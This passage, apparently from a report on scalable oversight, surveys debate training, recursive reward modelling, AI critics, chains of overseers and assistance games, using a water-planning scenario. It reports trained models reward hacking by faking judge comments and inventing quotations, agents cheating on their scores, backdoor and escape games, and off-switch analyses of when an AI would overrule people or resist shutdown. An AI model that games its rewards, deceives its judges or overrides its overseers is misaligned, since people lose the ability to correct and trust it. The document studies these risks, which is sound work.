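The strongest evidence for debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. One copy of the model solved the problem, and in the debate condition another copy criticised the solution under a word limit of 50 to 150. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not get. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

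Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions had them. The judge's reviews got shorter and more superficial, and accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Developers who train an AI to write long-range plans would have this problem.

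The debates themselves were less reassuring. Before the researchers set a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. They think a model trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. But the word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to quibble over them because it was rewarded for doing so.

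When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply partly fixed this. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals didn't help, but their critics had not been trained to win, so they had little incentive to mislead the judge.

Another test bears directly on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic on solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned reasonably well to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. An AI that knows which groundwater forecast is right might have the same trouble learning to convince the officials.

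### Testing debate on a choice with no right answer

All of these accuracy figures were measured against known correct answers. Nobody has such answers for choosing between the river and the smallholdings, or for deciding whether a risk is worth taking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to tasks without a verifiable answer. They expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in those tasks.

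*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) did use subjective questions, with a language model as the judge. It measured persuasion because it couldn't measure accuracy. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, and the judge's prior beliefs also had a significant effect. If this holds for human judges, and two copies of an AI that both lean towards farming debate the river and the farms, the farms would have the more persuasive advocate even though both copies did as they were told.

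Researchers could test debate on such a choice by measuring something other than accuracy. Suppose 3,000 residents choose between a plan that keeps the river flowing and one that saves the smallholdings, with the factual consequences agreed in advance. A week before the experiment, each resident writes down how much they care about the river and the smallholdings. Everyone then reads a neutral summary. A third of them read nothing more, a third also talk to an AI consultant, and a third also read a debate between two copies of the AI. As in the experiment with the farm analysts, a coin flip decides which plan the AI secretly leans towards. The consultant argues for that plan. In the debate, both copies lean towards it, but one has to argue against it.

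The researchers would measure how much the residents' choices depend on the coin flip. If 65 percent choose the river when the AI leans that way and 35 percent do when it leans the other way, the AI's lean has shifted the result by 30 points. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points, so the experiment could distinguish a large influence from a small one.

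Residents who ignored the AI and guessed would also show no influence, so the researchers need to know whether the choices are good by the residents' own standards. All 3,000 could spend the following weekend hearing from farmers, anglers and engineers, with no AI involved, and then choose again. A resident who makes the same choice again has some reason to think the first one was her own. She might also be sticking to what she said before, but then the whole group's final choices would still depend on the coin toss, and the researchers would see it.

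The researchers could add one item that does have a right answer. Both summaries would leave out the flooded cemetery, which appears in the debaters' files and which other residents have already said would matter to them. The researchers would then count how many people in each group mention it when explaining their choice.

Debate would succeed if the AI's leaning moved choices by less than 10 points, compared with perhaps 30 for consultancy, and if more people kept their choice after the weekend than in the group that read only the summary. More of them should also have heard about the cemetery. If debate reduced the AI's influence but people changed their minds as often as after reading the summary, it would have protected them from the AI without helping them decide. The worst result would be that people all chose the plan the coin had picked, whether they had put the river or the farms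 first, and said afterwards that the debate had helped them make up their own minds.

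## Recursive oversight

In a debate, the officials still have to judge the last argument on their own. Recursive oversight would help them by using AI to check AI work, in layers meant to rest on human judgment. People first judge tasks simple enough to judge alone. An AI trained on those judgments then helps them judge harder tasks, and they repeat the process until, in principle, they can judge a fifty-year water plan. As in a proof by induction, the first layer has to be sound, and each layer has to make the next one sound.

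### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a version of recursive oversight called iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the current AI answer these, and the person combines their answers into one. The AI then trains on the combined answer to learn to answer the original question directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved AI, so together they can handle slightly harder questions.

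At first the AI answers at random and the person has to work out the answers alone. If everything goes well, the AI ends up approximating the answers that an enormous team of copies of that person would give.

One of their examples resembles the water office. A city has to choose between two designs for a transit system, and an AI that learned from real outcomes would have to wait ten years for each new example. With amplification, a person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the AI split these into narrower questions, such as how often each system would break down and what similar projects have cost. Someone then has to combine the answers by deciding how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept. Christiano and colleagues hope the AI will learn these value judgments from the person along the way.

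To reduce the person's work, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this model then produces the training examples. In the experiments, a fixed program took the person's place and split five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The AI learned to solve each kind from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, these puzzles are easy to split, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up real problems.

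*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of amplification in which the person and copies of the AI produce answers for the AI to imitate. As a safeguard, they also inspect the AI from time to time during training.

### Judging with help from the previous AI

In recursive reward modelling, people judge finished work instead of building up an answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI using a reward model that predicts people's ratings. This first AI then helps people rate the work of a second AI, which later helps them rate the work of a third. At each layer after the first, people use the previous AI's help to rate work they couldn't judge alone. Their ratings train a new reward model, which is used to train a more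 capable AI.

Their example is an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person too long, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person can judge whether the assistant does it well. In the water office, assistants might list who would lose water in each kind of drought or explain how the plan differs from the region's last one.

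The design assumes that work is usually easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects as one reason outcomes are hard to judge, citing the example of a new gene released into an ecosystem. An assistant can predict such effects, but then the person has to judge the prediction.

She also has to think of everything that needs judging. If no assistant looks at some aspect of the work, the next AI may change it however it likes to raise its score elsewhere. In the water plan, the overlooked aspect might be the village cemetery. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI could list the things to judge while another looks for omissions. They expect her share of the work to shrink with each layer and her contribution to become more abstract.

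The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that even with good ratings, people would need tools for looking inside both the AI and its reward model to prevent deceptive behaviour that the ratings don't reveal.

### Critics for human reviewers

In the simplest design, which has a single layer, an AI critic writes down what might be wrong with an answer, and a person decides which criticisms are right and rates the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of stories and articles. People found about 50 percent more flaws with a critic's help. When other people had written summaries to mislead them, reviewers with a critic were also 50 percent more likely to find the intended flaw.

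OpenAI later trained a critic for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide bugs in programs and describe them, so that the critic had known flaws to find. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers in 63 percent of cases.

The researchers also gave the critic answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who checked its report agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critic, they gave a much lower rating only 6 percent of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged.

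The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. The water officials could reject a false alarm about a pump, but not one about the groundwater forecast.

A critic model may also detect flaws that it can't explain. Saunders and colleagues measured how well models could tell flawed answers from sound ones and how well they could point out the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models got larger. The officials might therefore get an accurate warning about year thirty without an explanation, and would have to decide whether to reject a plan because of it.

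### What happens to small errors

Suppose the water plan is sound only if fifty sub-answers are all correct, and an AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

The officials could have three AIs check each sub-answer and go with the majority. A majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are, which for independent checkers happens about 0.12 percent of the time. The chance that all fifty sub-answers are right rises to about 94 percent. But checkers that learned from the same data in the same way will tend to make the same mistakes, and the gain shrinks quickly:

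| Who checks each sub-answer | Chance that one is right | Chance that all fifty are right |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 98% | 36% |
| Three AIs with independent errors | 99.9% | 94% |
| Three AIs that share half their errors | 99.0% | 60% |
| Three AIs that share all their errors | 98% | 36% |

In the third row, one percent of the sub-answers fool all three AIs, so adding more AIs of the same kind would barely help.

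Nobody seems to have measured how many errors the layers of such a system share, but there is reason to expect many. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write summaries and criticise them, so that the critic could detect any mistake the writer could detect. By the same logic, such a critic will usually miss mistakes that come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

With each extra layer, the parts must be more accurate. To be 90 percent sure of a plan with fifty parts, the officials need each part to be wrong no more than about once in 475 times. If each part depends on fifty smaller parts, each smaller part can be wrong only about once in 24,000 times. In the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used, accuracy dropped slightly with each level of difficulty, because a correct answer at one level needed several correct answers from the level below. The drop was small enough that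 the AI still learned all five kinds of puzzle.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would grow from layer to layer. They hope that groups of AIs, or AIs trained to look for mistakes, could reduce them. *EnsemW2S* (2024) lends this some support, reporting a significant improvement from combining several weak models to train a stronger one. The fifty-part calculation is also more vulnerable to errors than some arguments, like the one from 66 of 99 test wells, which can hold despite a few errors.

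### Sound parts and a harmful whole

All of these calculations assume that if every part is right, the plan is right. Consequences don't always divide up that neatly.

Rain, leaking mains and irrigated fields all refill the region's aquifer. Suppose the aquifer gains 20 million cubic metres of water a year more than the wells take out. The plan includes three measures, each of which would reduce that gain by 9 million cubic metres a year: repairing the mains, irrigating more efficiently, and adding new town wells. Three AI reviewers each look at a different measure, and each correctly reports that the aquifer would still gain 11 million cubic metres a year.

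Any two of the measures together would leave a gain of 2 million cubic metres of water a year, but all three produce a loss of 7 million. If the wells can reach 175 million cubic metres of stored water and the measures are in place by year five, the wells run dry in year thirty. No reviewer has made a mistake, and even a review of every pair of measures would have found nothing wrong.

The officials could catch this by keeping a ledger. Each reviewer would report what a measure does to the aquifer, the river and the budget, and someone would total the effects. This works when the effects add up and the ledger tracks the right ones. It fails when one measure changes the effect of another, as when higher prices lead farmers to plant different crops, which changes how much water efficient irrigation saves. Checking combinations directly soon becomes impractical, since fifty measures have 1,225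 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

Another option is to have one AI assess the whole plan at once. It might well notice the falling aquifer, but it would be making the kind of judgment that the officials split up because they couldn't check it. Christiano and colleagues recognise this tension, saying that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They want the trained AI to be free to consider the whole problem, and splitting only has to help a little in each round for training to make progress. That answers the worry about efficiency, but every training example can still miss an interaction that no sub-question covers.

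Dividing work among AIs may also affect how well they serve people's goals. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those found by single agents.

### Putting a model between novices and experts

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test whether help from AI improves human judgment. The test uses a model that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The first group tries to get good answers with the model's help, and researchers compare those answers with the experts'.

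Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with multiple-choice exam questions and questions about long texts. According to McAleese and colleagues' summary, people working with a model were more accurate than either the people or the model alone. This is encouraging for the early layers of a recursive system, where the officials could ask engineers to play the experts, but the test can't be run for later layers because no group of people could play the experts there.

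### Chains of overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often oversight works as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and predicts how often one player will beat another. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

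Each model had a rating for general capability and separate ratings for playing each side of each game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how skill in a game rises with general capability, then used the lines to estimate how often people could oversee an AI that is 400 points more capable than the best model they trust:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who improves as models become more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
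|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both sides, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Only the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Only the overseer | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In all four games, the success rate falls further as the gap widens.

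These estimates already assume the best possible chain of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger. If the check succeeds, people trust the stronger model and use it to check the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, with p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)),

where n is the number of steps and, in each step, O is the overseer's rating in the game and A is the rating of the AI it is checking.

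Suppose an oversight game favours overseers so much that a trusted model is an even match for an AI 400 points more capable, and skill in the game rises point for point with general capability. Checking that AI directly works 50 percent of the time. Adding a model halfway between them replaces that check with two easier ones. Each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With ten small steps, each check would succeed 89 percent of the time, but all ten would succeed only 31 percent of the time. Extra layers therefore help up to a point. If the game favours the AI that is trying to get past its overseer, a single step appears to be best.

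Even the 58 percent chain fails about 42 percent of the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues point out that American nuclear reactors must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Developers would also need to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If each generation had a 10 percent chance of escaping control for good, the chance that people had lost control would exceed 50 percent after seven generations.

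The estimates are rough because Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and assumed that the steps in a chain are independent, so errors shared between layers could change the results. The models were also instructed to deceive, and many of the backdoors they wrote would have been obvious to a person. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but not ones that were harder to spot. Since language models did all the overseeing, the games don't show how much a person at the start of the chain would add.

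### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a different way for a weaker overseer to train a stronger AI. A weaker model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers found that this training can bring out abilities in the stronger model that the weaker one lacks. The stronger model already knows a lot about the subject, so it may need the labels mainly to work out what task it is meant to do.

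Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. For example, if the teacher scores 60 and the student would score 80 when trained on perfect labels, then a student that scores 70 when trained on the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude do research on this problem. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000. The teacher and student were both small models, with roughly half a billion and four billion parameters respectively.

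The result may not carry over to larger systems. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the results "vanished in production". The agents also cheated on their scores in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. They could improve their methods so quickly because a server scored every attempt. Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded this way, and that the main difficulty now is designing good tests.

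### What AI companies use

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. McAleese and colleagues' work on code critics is consistent with this. They took most of their data from ChatGPT's training pipeline, but present the critic as a research result and only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They say they don't know when a second step would be appropriate, or whether critics can be used effectively for this purpose.

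AI companies do use AI to check AI in simpler ways. Anthropic says it uses a method called hierarchical summarization to monitor for misuse of models that can operate a computer. A model summarizes individual records and then summarizes the summaries, so a person can review far more activity. The method has layers, but it is meant to find misuse and doesn't train people or models to judge harder work.

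Other layers of oversight have appeared because people can't keep up. Bodkin and colleagues cite a post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, in which he says Anthropic is at a stage where AI reviews code automatically and people step in only for exceptions. They also quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who says that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one wrote. Astra is the company's strongest model. The second Astra is likely to share many of the first one's blind spots, and nobody has published how many errors it misses.

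### Goals or labels

The person at the base of a recursive system might contribute either labels or goals. A label records that one plan is better than another. A goal also specifies what the plan is for, and so what would make a different plan better still.

In weak-to-strong training, the student is supposed to overrule its teacher when the teacher is wrong. If a town official miscounts the pumps and the AI learns the right number anyway, everyone is better off. But if she labels the plan that protects the river as the better one, and the AI treats this as another mistake because most towns in its training data preferred cheap water, it has replaced her goal with someone else's. Researchers can tell a corrected mistake from a replaced goal when they have the right answers, but on a question of values her label may be the only evidence.

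Amplification gives the person more room to contribute goals, because she decides which questions to ask and how to weigh the answers. But value judgments also arise in subquestions far below the top-level question. In the transit example, the question of how much people care about the future compared with the present sits two levels below "compare the total cost of the two designs". The answer to that question could determine the choice of water plan, since 100 million euros of damage in year thirty counts as about 74 million today at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, but only about 23 million at 5 percent.

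If every question splits into ten at each of three levels, someone has to combine answers at 111 points. An official who handles only the top question makes one of those decisions, while copies of the AI make the other 110, including the choice of discount rate. She might never learn that anyone had chosen a discount rate. The AI may have learned to choose as she would, but only if her earlier decisions showed how much she cares about the distant future.

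The labels also depend on who this person is. In the water office, an official who cares about farms would give different labels from one who cares about the river. Leike and colleagues describe one AI that serves one user, and they set aside whose preferences the AI should follow and how to balance different people's preferences. As with the two briefs, the region could run the whole process once with each official at the base and see whether the plans differ.

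People could also state their goals openly in a constitution, an approach Anthropic introduced in 2022, instead of having the AI infer them from ratings. The officials could write that a flowing river matters more than cheap water, and the same sentence could guide every layer. Someone would still have to decide whether a trickle counts as flowing and how many dry days in August are acceptable.

The copies of the AI could pass such questions back up to the officials. The officials would then still choose the discount rate, as long as the copy that came across it recognised it as a question of values and not an accounting detail. Copies that passed up too few questions would be setting goals on their own, but if they passed up every question that might involve a value, the officials would soon have thousands to answer, with no more time than they had for the 200,000 pages.

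## AI that infers human goals

The officials would have fewer questions to answer if the AI could work out their values from their behavior. An official who brings up the river at every meeting reveals something about her priorities, even if she never ranks them. An assistance game is a model of this arrangement, in which an AI serves a person's goals without being certain what they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that machines built on this model would defer to people, change only what they were sure people wanted changed, and let people switch them off.

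### Learning by watching

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known version of this approach. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, a number that measures how well things go by the person's standards. Only the person knows those standards. The robot begins with a probability for each set of standards she might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches her. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make coffee for her, not to seek coffee for itself.

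Since the person and the robot receive the same reward, she has a reason to teach it what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this would probably conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she likes them about equally and make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

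For years, researchers could solve only tiny games of this kind, with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft. The player follows a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. With simulated players, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

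Unlike the Minecraft player, who has a blueprint and can see a misplaced block at once, the officials have no detailed plan for year thirty and can't see mistakes that far ahead. The assistant also needed a good model of how people behave. Models built on the assumption that people play almost perfectly predicted real players badly. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players, but nobody has similar recordings of officials planning well for fifty years.

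Finding the best strategy is also intractable in general, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They identify a class of games in which the person and the robot can settle the goal in a single step, because the person picks actions that reveal it and the robot expects her to. So far they have tested this on a simple block-building task.

### When agreement becomes evidence

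Debate and recursive oversight rely on a person eventually judging a proposal or an argument. In an assistance game, that judgment is just one piece of evidence about what people want, and the AI could also learn from old budgets, letters of complaint and how much residents water their gardens in dry weather. This could get around part of the evaluation gap, because the officials don't have to understand a groundwater model for the AI to learn that they would hate to flood the village cemetery.

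Officials would have to trust the AI's inference about their goals. Suppose the region has put off fixing its pipes for six years. The officials may care little about the future, or they may have had no money for repairs. Both explanations fit the record, and they lead to very different plans for year thirty.

The formal model also assumes that the person knows her own goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) adds the more realistic assumption that she can't write them down correctly. The officials are in a worse position because they are still finding out what they want and disagree with one another. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) notes that an impossibility theorem applies to the general case with several people. In practice, a farmer who knows that the AI is watching might irrigate more than he needs to, to make it overestimate how much he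 would lose in a drought.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a model of when an AI would let a person stop it. The AI can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either approves the plan or switches the AI off. The AI aims only to do what is good for her, but it isn't sure whether the plan is good for her.

Suppose the water office's AI believes that a plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the region and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI first asks an official who always approves good plans and stops bad ones, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never does worse by asking such a person, and does better whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either way.

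Real officials make mistakes. If an official gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whether the plan is good or bad, asking her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

Asking is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, only if ε is below 0.4. If the AI is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so asking is better only if ε is below 0.05.

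| AI's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which the AI should act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the AI should ask the official only when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. An official who errs 10 percent of the time is a useful check on an AI that is 80 percent sure, but not on one that is 95 percent sure. The AI therefore has less incentive to defer as its judgment improves relative to hers. The paper gives the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the officials' judgments about year thirty are barely better than chance, an AI with any real confidence in its forecast would have no reason to ask them about it.

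An AI should also keep asking for longer when a bad plan could do more harm. If such a plan would do the region 100 units of harm instead of 10, an AI that is 95 percent sure should keep asking until the officials' error rate reaches about 34 percent. An AI that properly accounts for irreversible damage would therefore keep asking longest about decisions that nobody can undo, provided the officials are still clearly better than chance at them.

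When the likely gain from acting is much larger than the possible loss, even a small chance of a misleading answer can make asking worse than acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that is 90 percent sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. Booking it would be worth 45 to her on average if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. Rob should book without asking if the chance that her answer misrepresents her wishes exceeds about 1.2 percent. The chance could easily be higher than that, because people mishear each other, change the subject and say yes to be polite.

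### Listening without obeying

Neth points out that wanting to learn from someone is different from deferring to her. If 2 percent of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. The water office's AI might likewise listen carefully at a hearing in every village but still build the reservoir it had already chosen.

An AI may have good reason not to ask permission, even when people judge perfectly by what they know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code to delete some files. The AI knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, while the person knows which version she has. Running old code on the new version does little damage, but running new code on the old version crashes her computer. The best policy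 is for the AI to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code. This policy scores 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if the AI always asks. If the AI always asked, a person with the old version couldn't tell which code it wanted to run, so she would refuse every time to avoid a crash and miss out on the old code that works on her computer.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI can observe everything the person observes, it never needs to defer. The officials may have little information about the aquifer that the AI lacks, so its main reason to ask them would be what they know about their own values. That reason weakens as the AI learns more about those values.

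Russell's group at Berkeley, CHAI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, disagree about whether an AI that is uncertain about human goals would defer to people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute in plain language. The institute objects that an uncertain AI would do better by learning all it can from people and then acting on its own conclusions than by obeying them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this. In their game, the AI can learn about the goal only from the person with the off switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself.

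Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, an AI with a correct model of her can do better for her by acting on the preferences it infers, even when that means disobeying her, than by following every order. As the AI learns her preferences, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

The same AI can do great harm if its model of what people value is wrong. Suppose it represents the officials' values as a mixture of price, supply, farms and river flow, and leaves out graves. The officials reject a reservoir that does well on all four because it would flood the cemetery. No mixture of the four can explain their refusal, so the AI treats it as a mistake and builds the reservoir. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that an AI whose model leaves out something people care about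 obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more. They recommend erring towards obedience until the models are better.

### Reasons to keep asking

Defenders of assistance games can reply that an AI may never become certain of what people value, because the same behaviour can fit many sets of values and people keep facing new choices. An AI could be 99 percent sure how a reservoir will affect the river but only 60 percent sure that people in the region would accept it.

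An AI that remains uncertain about people's goals has reason to defer to them only if asking them would reduce its uncertainty. When the officials themselves don't know how they would weigh the river against the farms in year thirty, the AI learns little from their answer. It then has more reason to keep options open than to follow their verdict. Developers can't solve this by making the AI less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an AI is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness as the number of options grows.

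Another reply is that an AI could value deference for its own sake. Say it is 95 percent sure of a plan and the officials err 30 percent of the time. Acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 6.5, so the AI will ask only if asking carries a bonus of more than 2.5. By the AI's own estimate, that bonus leads to worse decisions for the region. But suppose the AI is overconfident and only 60 percent of such plans are good. Then acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 3, so the bonus protects the region by making the AI ask when its mistaken estimate would have led it to act.

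*The Oversight Game* (2025) takes a similar approach, in which the AI is willing to ask because of the rewards it learns from, whether or not it is uncertain about values. Such rewards are hard to design. In the water office, for example, an AI that earned a bonus for every request might split one decision into 500 requests. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so.

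The AI could also learn from the people it serves that it should defer to them. If residents care about governing themselves, a plan that the AI carries out without asking is worth less to them than the same plan with their consent. That gives the AI a reason to ask them even if they judge groundwater poorly. But this would protect residents only if the AI understood that they want real influence, since otherwise it could satisfy them with a vote that changes nothing.

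### What people say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express in words, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two as guides for an AI. They had 267 adults in the United States make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices, which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict, with different copies given different information.

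| What the AI had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Past choices were a better guide than written instructions by a small but statistically significant margin, and two carefully selected choices were enough to match the instructions. Choices worked better for 46 percent of people and instructions for 28 percent, with no difference for the rest. The advantage of choices was larger for people who departed more often from the standard economic theory of risk, perhaps because their preferences are harder to put into words.

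People also had to choose one of the two guides to instruct an AI that could affect their pay. Leaving out ties, 56 percent chose the one that suited them better, which is not significantly better than guessing. So the officials might be wrong about whether the AI should follow their written brief or their voting record.

The experiment counts a person's own later choice as the right answer, which makes sense for small lotteries but less sense for the region, which has postponed repairs for six years while its officials wrote that future generations matter as much as their own. An AI would neglect year thirty if it learned from their choices, but protect it if it followed their statements. Ellis and Huang suggest further research on cases like this, where present bias may make people's choices differ from their statements.

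They also gave AI models both kinds of information. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49 percent. If models differed in the same way when planning, the region's choice of supplier would help determine whether its plan reflected what officials say or what they do.

The AI-written instructions suggest a way to combine the two. The AI could draft a description of the officials' values from their record and have them correct it. The officials should write their own version first, because the analysts in Anthropic's experiment adopted their agent's arguments without noticing.

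### What people would want if they knew more

If people's words and choices are both poor guides to what they want, an AI might try to serve the preferences they would have under better conditions. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

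An AI that serves people's informed wishes is attractive for long-range planning. The officials want cheap water partly because they don't know that it will empty the aquifer, and such an AI would take the aquifer into account. Similarly, a good doctor withholds a drug from a patient who asks for it without knowing he is allergic to it.

The doctor can tell the patient about the allergy and hear him change his mind, but nobody can check an extrapolation over fifty years this way. There may also be many ways to extrapolate. An official who spends a month with the smallholders and then a month with the anglers might end up favouring the farms, while the reverse order might lead her to favour the river, even though she would be fully informed in both cases. Someone has to choose the order, or a rule for averaging over orders, and that choice could determine which plan is chosen. Conitzer's imagined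 council faced a harder version of this problem on behalf of the ants.

An AI also has less reason to let people switch it off if it serves the preferences they would have with full information instead of their present ones. Suppose the officials misjudge their present wishes 5 percent of the time, but 30 percent of their verdicts differ from what the AI thinks they would want with full information. Measured against those informed wishes, the officials are wrong 30 percent of the time, so an AI that is only 80 percent sure of its plan already has reason to overrule them. It would treat their refusal as weak evidence of what they would want if they were fully informed.

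### A committee that never meets

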